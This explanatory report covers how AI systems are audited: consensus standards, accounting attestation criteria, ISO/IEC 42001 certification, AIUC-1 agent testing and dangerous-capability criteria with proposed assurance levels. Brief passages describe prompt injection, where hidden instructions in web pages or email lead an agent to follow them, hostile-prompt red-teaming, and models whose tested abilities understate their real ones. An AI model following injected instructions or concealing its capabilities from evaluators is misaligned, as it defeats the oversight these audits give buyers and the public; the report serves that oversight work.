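# Consensus standards and audit criteria for AI systems, in general, by risk and by use

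## What AI audits measure against

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with stated criteria and reports the result. An audit criterion is a statement that the evidence can support or contradict, such as "the company tests each new version of a model before release" or "the speech-recognition program mishears no more than one word in twenty". Financial auditors take their criteria from rules that US regulators and accountants have developed since the stock-market crash of 1929. AI auditors have far fewer established criteria, and people disagree about who should write the missing ones and what they should cover.

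*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) recommends that auditors "adhere to consensus standards and audit criteria where possible". According to the report, some criteria will be specific to a risk, such as dangerous capabilities in a foundation model (a general model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses), and others to a use, such as discriminatory impact in hiring. The report came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. It followed NTIA's 2023 *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, which asked how outsiders could get reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe, and drew more than 1,400 comments.

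The report's advice is for government and does not bind auditors or companies. It was written under President Biden and built on his October 2023 executive order. By March 2025, the White House under President Trump was collecting comments on its own AI plan.

The qualifier "where possible" matters because, as Goodman acknowledged, the standards still needed much work and firms were already selling audits. Goodman therefore said that auditors without a consensus standard should "show their work" by disclosing their choices of method and the criteria for their own independence, so that others could judge the audit. In earlier comments, the accounting firm PwC objected that, without a generally accepted body of standards, readers cannot tell from the word "audit" how much effort the auditor made or how much assurance the findings provide. BSA, a trade association for software companies, warned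 that different audits might measure against different benchmarks. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), found that people still used "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably for exercises with quite different aims.

### Rules for the accounts and rules for the auditor

The audit of a US public company relies on two sets of standards. Accounting standards govern the company's financial statements, including when it may count a sale as revenue. A private non-profit body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), writes them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognises them as generally accepted. Auditing standards govern the auditor's work, such as how to plan it, how much evidence to collect and what to put in the report. For public companies, these come from the Public Company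 Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. The PCAOB works under SEC oversight, and it also inspects and disciplines audit firms. It is still adding to its standards, and *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (Hagy, 2026) reports that it revised its standard-setting agenda in October 2026 after asking the public for comments on it for the first time.

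An auditor needs both a method for gathering evidence and criteria for judging it. Someone who carefully reads a well-chosen sample of sales contracts, but has no rule for when to count a sale, cannot reach a conclusion from that evidence.

Rules for AI auditors already exist. The American Institute of CPAs, the main membership body for US accountants, told the White House that its members would examine AI systems under its present attestation standards, the rules by which accountants report on matters other than financial statements. These standards cover planning, evidence, materiality, documentation and reporting (AICPA, 2025). *Proposed attestation changes*, in the Journal of Accountancy, explains that one section applies to every attestation engagement. The institute has an interest, since its members would sell the work, but accountants have used the standards for years on subjects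 such as data security.

They do not specify how accurate, fair or safe an AI system has to be. For that, the AICPA suggested that accountants might look to frameworks such as the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. No body backs such frameworks as the SEC backs the FASB. The accounting firm EY wrote in its *Comment Letter* to the NTIA that AI had no generally accepted, standardised accountability mechanism.

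PwC called financial reporting the "gold standard" for an AI regime to copy. The comparison helps separate the two rulebooks, but it makes AI seem easier to audit than it is. Company accounts reduce to sums of money, while an AI system can be accurate, insecure and discriminatory at once, and auditors have no common unit for combining those results.

### What makes a standard a consensus standard

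US policy has a definition. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the President, sets it out in OMB's Circular A-119 (2016). A voluntary consensus standard comes from a body whose process has five features:

- Openness. Interested parties can take part on equal terms, and the procedures are transparent.
- Balance. A broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates.
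- Due process. The body publishes its procedures, gives notice of meetings, allows time to review drafts, lets participants see each other's objections and resolves conflicts impartially.
- Appeal. Anyone who thinks the body broke its own procedures can get an impartial hearing.
- Consensus. The participants reach general agreement, which need not be unanimous.

Federal agencies must use consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would conflict with the law or be impractical. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, which is common in AI, an agency may adopt a standard from elsewhere, write one, or ask a standards organisation to produce one. The definition of a standard excludes institutional codes of ethics, so a company's published AI principles do not count, however many people the company consulted.

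All five tests concern procedure, so a committee can satisfy every one and still publish a standard too vague to audit against, because people with opposed interests agree more easily on broad wording. A formally open process can also be hard to access in practice. Goodman calculated that reading the international standards commenters had cited would cost more than $1,700, and noted that at least one draft was visible only to members of the standards bodies. Commenters also complained that industry dominates the process. If so, it fails the test of balance.

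### When a criterion is good enough to use

Accountants apply a second set of tests to the content of a criterion. Under PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, a 2001 attestation standard, a suitable criterion is objective (free from bias), measurable (it permits reasonably consistent measurements), complete (it leaves out nothing that would change the conclusion) and relevant to the subject. AICPA listed the same four tests in its letter about AI and added that a framework such as NIST's must pass them before an accountant may use it as criteria.

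Suppose a company sells speech-recognition software to call centres and proposes the criterion "the system is fair". The criterion is relevant, since callers care about fairness. It is not measurable, because one auditor could compare error rates between accents, another could check whether the training recordings included every accent, and the two could reach opposite results about the same product. It is not objective, because the seller can steer the auditor towards whichever interpretation suits the product. It is also incomplete, because it leaves out which speakers count and how large a gap between them matters. The PCAOB instructs accountants to decline an engagement when the criteria are this vague, even if the engagement is a lighter review rather than a full examination.

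Now suppose the criterion reads: "On 10,000 recorded calls that the buyer selected, the system's word error rate for each of five listed accents is at most two percentage points above its rate for the accent it handles best." Two competent auditors would get nearly the same figures, and the seller controls neither the choice of recordings nor how the criterion is interpreted. Its relevance depends on how closely the recordings resemble real calls. Its main weakness is completeness, because it does not cover callers with a sixth accent or a speech impairment. A bank that wants to know whether all its customers can use the telephone line would need further criteria.

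None of the four tests sets the threshold of two. Somebody has to decide how much worse a system may work for one group than for another, and that is a value judgement. CDT told the NTIA that a standard for bias audits may have to specify how much variation across race or gender is permissible, if any. Goodman agreed that what counts as problematic discrimination depends on the law and norms of each field, and doubted that technical standards bodies were equipped to settle such questions alone.

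The PCAOB's rules for accountants allow several suitable criteria for the same subject. For example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by whether it resolved every complaint, and another by repeat purchases within three months. Criteria from expert groups that follow due process, including public comment, ordinarily count as suitable, which favors consensus standards. But the company or its client selects the criteria, and an honest audit against lenient criteria will still produce a clean report. Bogen therefore advises evaluators to define the acceptable range of results before they run the test.

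### "Shall", "should" and what each lets an auditor conclude

Standards organisations publish requirements and guidelines. An organisation can fail only the requirements, which use the word "shall"; guidelines use "should" or "may". For example, ISO/IEC 23894, an international guideline on AI risk, includes the advice that top management "should consider" how to communicate its risk policies to stakeholders. A company whose managers briefly considered this and then did nothing has followed the advice. ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI, does contain requirements.

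Raji, Costanza-Chock and Buolamwini, whose 2022 work on third-party audits Goodman cites, wanted standards to serve "as guidelines, not deployment checklists", and other commenters feared that audits would become box-ticking. Guidelines also stay useful longer in a field that changes quickly. Goodman replied that guidelines "do not constitute compliance regimes".

The same difficulty arises with standards that define a measurement but set no limit. A standard might specify how to calculate the gap in error rates between accents without setting how large a gap is acceptable. Experts can often agree on the method when they cannot agree on the limit, and OMB tells agencies that largely empirical standards for measurement or testing ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards with less objective content. An auditor using such a standard can report the gap, but can report that the system passed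 only if a law, a contract or the company's own policy sets a limit. As Goodman put it, neither governments nor the public can assume that whoever complies with such a standard has managed the risk acceptably.

Criteria can also cover either process or outcomes. A process criterion concerns what people in the organisation do, such as whether staff investigate each complaint about the system within ten days. An outcome criterion concerns what the system does, such as its error rate. Financial audits cover both, examining the figures and the controls that produced them. In the US, OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards, which set the required result and leave the method open, over prescriptive ones, which set the design or the method. That preference makes sense where people can measure the result. For many AI risks they can't yet do so reliably, so process criteria may be all that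 an auditor has, and a company could document every risk review and still release a bad system.

### Checking a claim and checking against a baseline

An auditor can test an AI system against its developer's own claims. If a vendor advertises that its software reads 90 percent of X-rays correctly, the auditor tests whether it does. Trail of Bits, a security firm, recommended to the NTIA that audits assess performance against verifiable claims like this one rather than accepted benchmarks. Such audits catch false advertising, and they can begin at once because they need no consensus standard. But a hospital can learn from the audit only that the 90 percent figure is accurate, not whether it is good enough for its patients. A vendor can also make the audit easier to pass by claiming less.

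An auditor can answer the hospital's question by checking the system against an outside baseline, if one exists. PwC proposed combining this with the checking of claims: management asserts that the system complies with a named standard, and the auditor checks that assertion, much as in a financial audit, so the result is only as good as the standard. Goodman considered checking claims the minimum and recommended that, "regardless of claims made", an audit should also apply substantive criteria developed with a broad range of stakeholders. The areas for review would include risk management, data quality, documentation and internal controls.

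### Criteria for every system, for one risk and for one use

A general criterion applies to any AI system. One example is that the developer keeps monitoring the system after release and records what it finds.

A risk-specific criterion covers one kind of harm, whatever the product. For biological weapons, the criterion might be that a model gives an untrained person no substantial help beyond what a search engine offers. Developers tie such criteria to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards.

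A deployment-specific criterion applies to one use. For hiring, an auditor might calculate the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, and compare it with a threshold.

A single product can be audited against general, risk-specific and use-specific criteria. If a software firm builds a tool for screening job applicants on a foundation model, an auditor could examine the firm's monitoring records, the underlying model's answers about pathogens, and the proportion of women and men the tool puts forward at a particular employer. The evidence for each comes from a different source, often a different company. Goodman imagined a common baseline with add-on modules for particular sectors or for foundation models.

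People disagree about what AI audits should prioritise and who should have the final say. Some want common standards in every audit before anything else, so that results are comparable; BSA took a similar position in its comment to the NTIA. Others give priority to dangerous capabilities. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, recommended requiring developers of foundation models to undergo outside audits both before and after deployment. A third group starts from how AI is used. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, wanted sector regulators to tailor accountability mechanisms to each use. Still others hold that public authorities must set the limits, whoever writes the measurements, because a voluntary standard cannot compel anyone and an industry committee has no mandate to decide how much harm is acceptable. Many people hold more than one of these views.

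Part of the dispute is factual: whether tests of dangerous capabilities can support a pass or a fail or only an informed opinion, whether employers behave differently once a fixed bias criterion applies to them, and whether a result about a model still holds once a company has built a product on it. The NTIA's commenters also disagreed about whether anyone can write standards quickly enough to be useful. The HR Policy Association, which represents the personnel chiefs of large companies, argued against requiring outside audits of hiring tools because mature, auditable standards for bias did not yet exist. Goodman granted that the field was immature and that some requirements might have to wait, but expected the field to mature faster if the government began to require audits.

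## The case for common standards in every audit

Supporters of common standards want every AI audit to use the same published criteria and methods, whatever else it covers. Without a common standard, a bank choosing between two suppliers of speech-recognition software, each with a clean audit report, may have no way of telling which report deserves more trust. One auditor might have spent two days reading the supplier's policies, while the other spent a month testing the software on recorded calls.

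PwC, BSA and Salesforce all argued to the NTIA for common audit standards. PwC also complained that the word "audit" on its own conveys nothing about "the qualifications of the provider". Salesforce wrote that with standard definitions and methods, "audits would be more consistent and lead to more confidence". Goodman thought the shortage of consensus standards might hinder auditors most when they evaluate foundation models.

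PwC, Salesforce and BSA all have a commercial interest in common standards. PwC sells AI assurance, and its *Building trust in your AI systems* pitches it to companies that are preparing to sell AI products. Salesforce and BSA's members sell software, and one audit that every customer accepts would cost them less than a different audit for each customer.

A more recent example is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which calls on large AI developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies to do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so this argument also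 comes from someone with a commercial interest.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the certification audit

The best-known common standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. Their joint AI committee has dozens of other standards, but people sometimes view 42001 and its companions as the flagships, according to NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a presentation from March 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation manages its work with AI, much as ISO 9001 covers how it manages quality. To be certified, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds.

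The supplier of call-centre software would first define the scope. It might include its speech-recognition product and leave out an emotion-detection tool that it is still piloting. The certificate states the scope, so a bank that wants the emotion-detection tool can see that nobody audited it, provided the bank reads the scope.

Next, the supplier works through the 38 controls in an annex to the standard, which cover topics such as data quality and origin, the records engineers keep while building a system, and the information users receive. The supplier writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it applies and gives reasons for leaving out the rest. The auditor examines those reasons. A firm that only uses bought-in AI might reasonably leave out some controls on development, but a firm that trains its own models would struggle to justify doing so.

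The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. In stage 1, an accredited certification body reviews the management system's documents and design. In stage 2, it looks at how the system operates. If the supplier's policy requires an impact assessment before every release, the auditor might pick six of last year's releases, ask for their assessments, check whether each is dated before its release, and interview the people who wrote them.

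Each requirement that the supplier fails to meet is a nonconformity. If one of the six assessments lacks a signature, the auditor would probably call the nonconformity minor, and the certifier can issue the certificate once it accepts the supplier's plan to fix it. If four of the six assessments do not exist, the control is not working. This is a major nonconformity, and the certifier has to verify the correction before it issues a certificate. People who took no part in the audit decide whether to certify. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier does a smaller surveillance audit each year.

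### Rules for the certifiers

A shared standard does not help buyers much if one certifier applies it carefully and another does not. ISO and the IEC already had a general rulebook, ISO/IEC 17021-1, for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. In July 2025 they added ISO/IEC 42006 for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2025) explains that auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how an organisation handles data quality, transparency and other problems particular to AI. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, adds that the standard sets specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff because this certification market is new.

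According to the contents list ISO published, the standard's 31 pages also cover conflicts of interest, outsourced work, appeals, complaints, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. A mandatory annex covers audit time, and a second annex gives examples of how to calculate it. Rules on audit time matter because certifiers compete on price, and the easiest way to undercut a rival is to spend fewer days on the audit.

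National accreditation bodies use 42006 to assess the certifiers. BSI, which is both Britain's standards body and a commercial certifier, has accreditation for 42001 from American, Dutch and British bodies, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Desai's question about who qualifies to do the work therefore has an answer for 42001, but not for the White House accord.

### What a 42001 certificate tells a buyer about the model

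Suppose the speech-recognition software mishears callers from Glasgow twice as often as callers from London. The standard sets no maximum error rate and no maximum gap between accents. The supplier has to assess the risk, but against criteria it sets itself. If it measured the gap, recorded it, judged it acceptable under those criteria and followed its own policy on telling customers, the auditor has no nonconformity to report. The supplier keeps its certificate without having to reduce the gap.

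Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rulebook for certifiers, a company may not put a management-system certification mark on a product or its packaging, because buyers could take it as a statement about the product. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of Europe's harmonised standards, which give those who follow them a legal presumption of compliance.

The certificate is still useful to the bank because it means an outsider has checked that particular people at the supplier are responsible for problems like this one, look for them, and keep records. If the bank later finds the Glasgow problem itself, it can ask for the risk assessment and learn what the supplier knew and when. A supplier without a management system may have nothing to hand over. The bank can reasonably expect the certified supplier to handle problems in an orderly way, but it would have to test the software, or pay someone to, before concluding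 that the software works well for the bank's customers.

### The NIST framework

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, covers much of the same ground as guidance. It groups its advice under four functions:

- Govern covers the organisation as a whole, including its policies, its lines of responsibility and the training of its staff.
- Map means establishing what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. For the speech-recognition supplier this would include finding out which accents the bank's customers have.
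- Measure means testing and tracking the risks that came up under Map, for example by calculating error rates for each accent.
- Manage means deciding which risks to deal with first and acting on them, which can include switching a system off.

The framework is guidance, so nobody can fail it. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the framework has no direct certification path. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, told the NTIA that a voluntary framework gives companies too little incentive to be accountable.

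The framework still affects audits. Some formal standards refer to it, and NIST offers "crosswalks" that match it to other frameworks and standards. A company that has organised its records around NIST's four functions has therefore done part of the work that other schemes require.

### What auditors do when standards are missing

With a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor gathers evidence on each requirement and reports whether the organisation conforms. Auditors still use judgement, for example when choosing which releases to sample or deciding whether a nonconformity is major. But two competent auditors should usually agree, and a reader who knows the standard knows roughly what they did.

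If only guidelines exist, the auditor can describe which parts of the guidance the organisation follows and leave the verdict to the reader. Alternatively, the organisation can first turn the guidance into commitments. For example, NIST's framework includes advice to keep tracking risks after release. To follow it, the supplier could promise to calculate error rates by accent every month and withdraw any version with a gap of more than two percentage points. An auditor can check the supplier against that promise if it meets the accountants' tests for a suitable criterion. The audit report should state that the supplier chose the two-point limit, or readers may assume that NIST did.

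Sometimes an auditor has neither a standard nor a guideline to follow. For example, a company might claim that its AI companion does not make lonely people more dependent on it. If there is no agreed way to measure dependence, the auditor must devise its own. Goodman's advice to disclose methods and independence criteria applies here. The auditor would state which version of the companion it tested, how many people used it and for how long, what counted as dependence, and what the study left out. It would also state who paid for the audit and whether it sells the company anything else.

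Goodman added that evaluators should generally use methods that others can repeat and present results in a standard format, though trade secrets can make repetition difficult. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US public-company auditors, asked for a consistent report format so that readers could compare engagements. Disclosure gives a second auditor enough information to repeat or dispute the work, but it does not stop the first auditor from picking a convenient method. A buyer still could not compare two AI companions whose auditors had invented different measures, which is the problem that PwC and BSA described.

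### A common core with modules

One objection to common standards is that AI systems have too little in common. Goodman's own examples, automated vehicles and test scoring, need quite different evaluations. Google DeepMind told the NTIA that baseline definitions were useful, but that how they apply would probably vary by jurisdiction, sector and use.

Goodman's answer is the modular approach, in which an audit would start from parent standards for examining particular processes, attributes or risks, and the auditor would add standards to suit the product and its sector. For the speech-recognition supplier, the parent standards might cover its data records, documentation and monitoring, and a speech module would cover error rates by accent. If the supplier built its product on another company's foundation model, a further module would cover that model, whose developer might already have a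 report on it.

Financial auditors already rely on one another's work. A company that pays its staff through an outside payroll processor relies on an audited report about the processor's controls instead of sending its own auditors to check them every year. The report also lists which parts of the job remain with the company. AI suppliers could pass similar reports down the supply chain, as long as each report specifies the model version and the tests performed.

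The ISO standards allow for this, and ISO notes that certifiers can build 42006 into wider schemes for certifying AI products and services. But the core is easier to agree on than the modules, because it consists mostly of good management. The speech module, for example, has to include a limit on how much worse the software may work for someone from Glasgow. If the core arrives years before the modules, buyers will compare products by their suppliers' paperwork.

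### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

Private bodies have begun to sell a combination that resembles a core and a module. The core is SOC 2, an examination in which an accountant uses AICPA criteria to report on a service company's controls over security and related matters. Corporate customers often ask for a SOC 2 report before they trust a cloud supplier with their data. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) announced a joint paper with the AICPA that argues for building on such existing services.

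The module is AIUC-1, a set of criteria for AI agents, which are systems that act on their own through tools such as a web browser or payment system. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls address risks outside SOC 2's scope, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them.

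In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would offer the two together. They call the result the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA has also put a draft update of the core, the SOC 2 criteria, out for comment until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*), and KPMG expects the changes to cover AI.

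*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the certification from the auditor's side. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited. The client chooses which agent to submit. AIUC looks for gaps in the client's policies and safeguards and helps close them. It then attacks the working system to check whether it invents facts, leaks data, follows injected instructions or uses its tools unsafely. Finally, an independent auditor evaluates the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. Most organisations finish in four to eight weeks.

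Sensiba, another audit firm, says that in the technical part the auditor must examine production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts before AIUC issues a certificate. Fieldguide (2026), a certified company that makes AI agents for accountants, reports that the test scenarios come from real incidents.

The tests also recur. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that contributed to the standard, describes quarterly red-teaming (attacks by friendly testers) and an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls. The certificate lasts 12 months, and according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* an agent needs a technical test at least every three months to keep it. An agent can change overnight when its maker switches the underlying model, so quarterly tests will catch some changes that an annual audit would miss for most of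 a year. Buyers may still be relying on results that are nearly three months old. Zeltser advises them to ask for the latest retest as well, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

AIUC-1 supplies evidence about behaviour that a 42001 audit does not, though its governance is weaker. Its contributors include people from Stanford, MIT, MITRE, Google Cloud and Cisco, but their involvement does not guarantee the balance and right of appeal that US policy requires of a consensus standard. AIUC also accredits the auditors itself, whereas independent national bodies accredit those who certify against 42001.

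Zeltser's main worry is that one company, AIUC, writes the criteria, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest, since they took fees from the companies they rated, and they gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives the company a reason to certify carefully, because it would bear the losses if certified agents failed. This argument has some force for losses that a policy covers, but the insurer is unlikely to lose money when a voice agent misunderstands a caller who then gives up on a refund.

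Desai calls the joint offering "a promising step". The same article argues that an evaluator who helped design the controls under review deserves scrutiny, and Sigman says AIUC helps clients develop missing safeguards before it tests them. A separate firm performs the final audit, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

### Uptake so far

Most of the public evidence on uptake comes from certifiers and their customers. In July 2026 the accounting firm Aprio gained accreditation to certify organisations on an international AI governance standard (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*). BSI certifies against 42001 and now also performs part of the AIUC-1 audit. Fieldguide has a 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. In November the software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic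 financial operations platform" to earn AIUC-1 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The Cloud Security Alliance's public registry of cloud and AI suppliers accepts 42001 certificates and, since June 2026, the AIUC-1 mark.

These announcements are good evidence that companies will pay for certification, but they provide no evidence that certified systems work better, because none compares incidents, error rates or complaints before and after certification, or between certified companies and others. Even if certified companies did better in such a comparison, certification might not be the reason, since careful companies may be more likely to apply.

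### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using an audit to look responsible without changing much. Some who warned the NTIA about it wanted more standards for that reason. Open MIC, a non-profit that works with shareholders of technology companies, wrote that without mandatory standards, companies have an incentive to "social wash" their AI assessments, giving investors the impression of responsible use without any meaningful effort. Global Partners Digital, a human-rights group, feared that impact assessments without measurable standards would provide "an appearance of accountability but not enough to achieve it".

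Critics make the same charge against audits that follow a standard. The company chooses the scope and the auditor, and under 42001 it also sets its own tolerance for risk. Audit firms want repeat business, and Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" examinations have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one. Some of its safety and society controls require judgements, yet a vendor can satisfy them with documents alone. Goodman also cited critics who argue that reliance on voluntary, flexible standards in cybersecurity has given companies too little reason to comply.

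In Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*, Schellman says, "We're not check-the-box auditors," but a buyer cannot do much with that assurance from the firm selling the audit. The certification process is a better answer to the charge of box-checking. A stage 2 auditor asks for last year's records, which are harder to produce on demand than a policy. The accreditation body can act against a certifier that passes clients without proper scrutiny. And because the criteria are public, an outsider can work out what a narrow audit left out, which is much harder when the client and the auditor have agreed on the criteria in private.

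That reply is persuasive only if somebody checks what the audit covered. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system, and wants reports to state their limits and auditors to disclose their commercial ties. Zeltser suggests that buyers ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. Large customers can insist on answers, and Goodman recommended that the federal government use its contracts to require suppliers to follow sound assurance practices. Desai concedes that an expensive process could shut out small developers. The bank's callers have no contract with the software supplier and will probably never see its certificate.

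## The case for criteria written for dangerous capabilities

Some researchers and evaluators want auditors to give priority to dangerous capabilities and to judge them against criteria written for that purpose. One reason is that nobody has a customer's leverage over the worst harms that a foundation model might make possible. A bank can refuse to buy speech-recognition software until the supplier produces a better audit, but if someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, most of the victims would have had no dealings with the developer or its customers.

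*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case. It defines "frontier" as general-purpose models and systems at most a year behind the best available. It proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify what frontier developers claim about safety and security, and to compare the developers' practices with relevant standards. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and two work for AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1. Their employers could gain work if the proposal succeeded.

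### Why a foundation model needs criteria of its own

An auditor of a bank's call-centre software can ask who the callers are and test the software on similar voices. A foundation model has no single use to test. One customer drafts contracts with it, another writes code, and a third builds a tutor for children. Audits of these products would not test for help with pathogens, because none of the customers wants it, but the underlying model may still be able to provide it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to start with the developer, where one improvement can benefit many products. They argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model.

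The gravest harms, such as biological attacks, are also rare, so an auditor cannot measure them as error rates the way a tester can count misheard words in 10,000 recorded calls. A record without attacks is weak evidence about a new model that can do more than earlier ones. Other industries often waited for a disaster before changing their rules. The United States began to require approval of medicines before sale only after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Supporters of dangerous-capability criteria want auditors to examine what a model could help someone do before anyone does it.

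A good management system does not solve this problem, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets a developer set its own tolerance for biological misuse, just as it lets the speech-recognition supplier set its own for gaps in accuracy between accents. The bank would probably notice within weeks that callers were being misheard, but a misjudgement about weapons might not become apparent until after an attack.

### The parts of a dangerous-capability criterion

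The criterion starts with a threat scenario that specifies who might cause the harm, with what skills and resources, and how the model would help. "Dangerous knowledge of biology" is too loose to test, since a university textbook might qualify. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is more specific. One scenario concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Another concerns well-funded teams that want to develop new weapons.

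A model crosses Anthropic's capability threshold for the first scenario if it can "significantly help" such people make or obtain these weapons and deploy them. Evaluators use the term "uplift" for how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the other tools they have. The result depends on which other tools are included in the comparison. For the threshold on new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If each developer instead compared its model with its rivals' latest ones, each could conclude that its own model added little, even as the total danger grew.

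The developer then needs a test that draws out the model's full ability, a process evaluators call elicitation. A model that fails at a task when a tester simply asks may succeed with better instructions, extra software or further training. METR (2024) advised evaluators to give the model at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best available supporting software. It called its recommendations "reasoned guesses" because it had not yet tested them in a full evaluation. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to test versions without safety guardrails, to find out how bad the outcome could be if the guardrails failed.

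Developers do not always use good technique when they test for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that some of its evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated the models' capabilities was low. Evaluators also disagree about whether such tests, even when done well, can support a pass or a fail.

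The fourth part sets out the safeguards and security that a developer needs above the threshold. Anthropic promises filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs, with exemptions for trusted users. It also promises red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls. Security belongs in the criterion because someone who stole the model could run it without the filters. An auditor would check that the filters resist attack and that the company protects the model from theft.

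Finally, a decision rule determines what the developer must do with the results. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

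Under Anthropic's looser rule, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The company says it expects to meet its own recommended standard for the first weapons scenario, but cannot guarantee that it will against attackers who keep adapting.

These frameworks are much more specific than "the model is safe", but they would probably not meet the accountants' test of measurability, because two competent auditors could disagree about what counts as "significantly" helping someone or "sufficiently" minimising a risk. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for "a strong argument" that people will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm through its products or by stealing its models. This lets the company use better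 tests as they appear, and it avoids fixing a test that developers could train their models to pass. But judging an argument requires much more discretion from an auditor than checking a two-point limit on error rates.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

A reader of an audit report also needs to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels describe confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the safety of the model, so an audit at a high AAL could show with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

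| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; safety documents, logs and staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
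| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The access above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

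Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. At AAL-1, the auditor might spend three weeks running its own biology tests and report that it found no evidence of substantial help. It would largely have to accept the company's account of how it trained the model. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat a sample of the company's tests, read the records of the release decision, interview staff, and check that the model it tested is the one customers use. These checks could reveal that the company had published only its most favourable results, but the auditor might still miss a secret training run.

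The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Those developers might include, for example, any company that at some point in the past year had a system within three months of the best then available. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026. They guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. AAL-4 is for cases where the parties expect cheating, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

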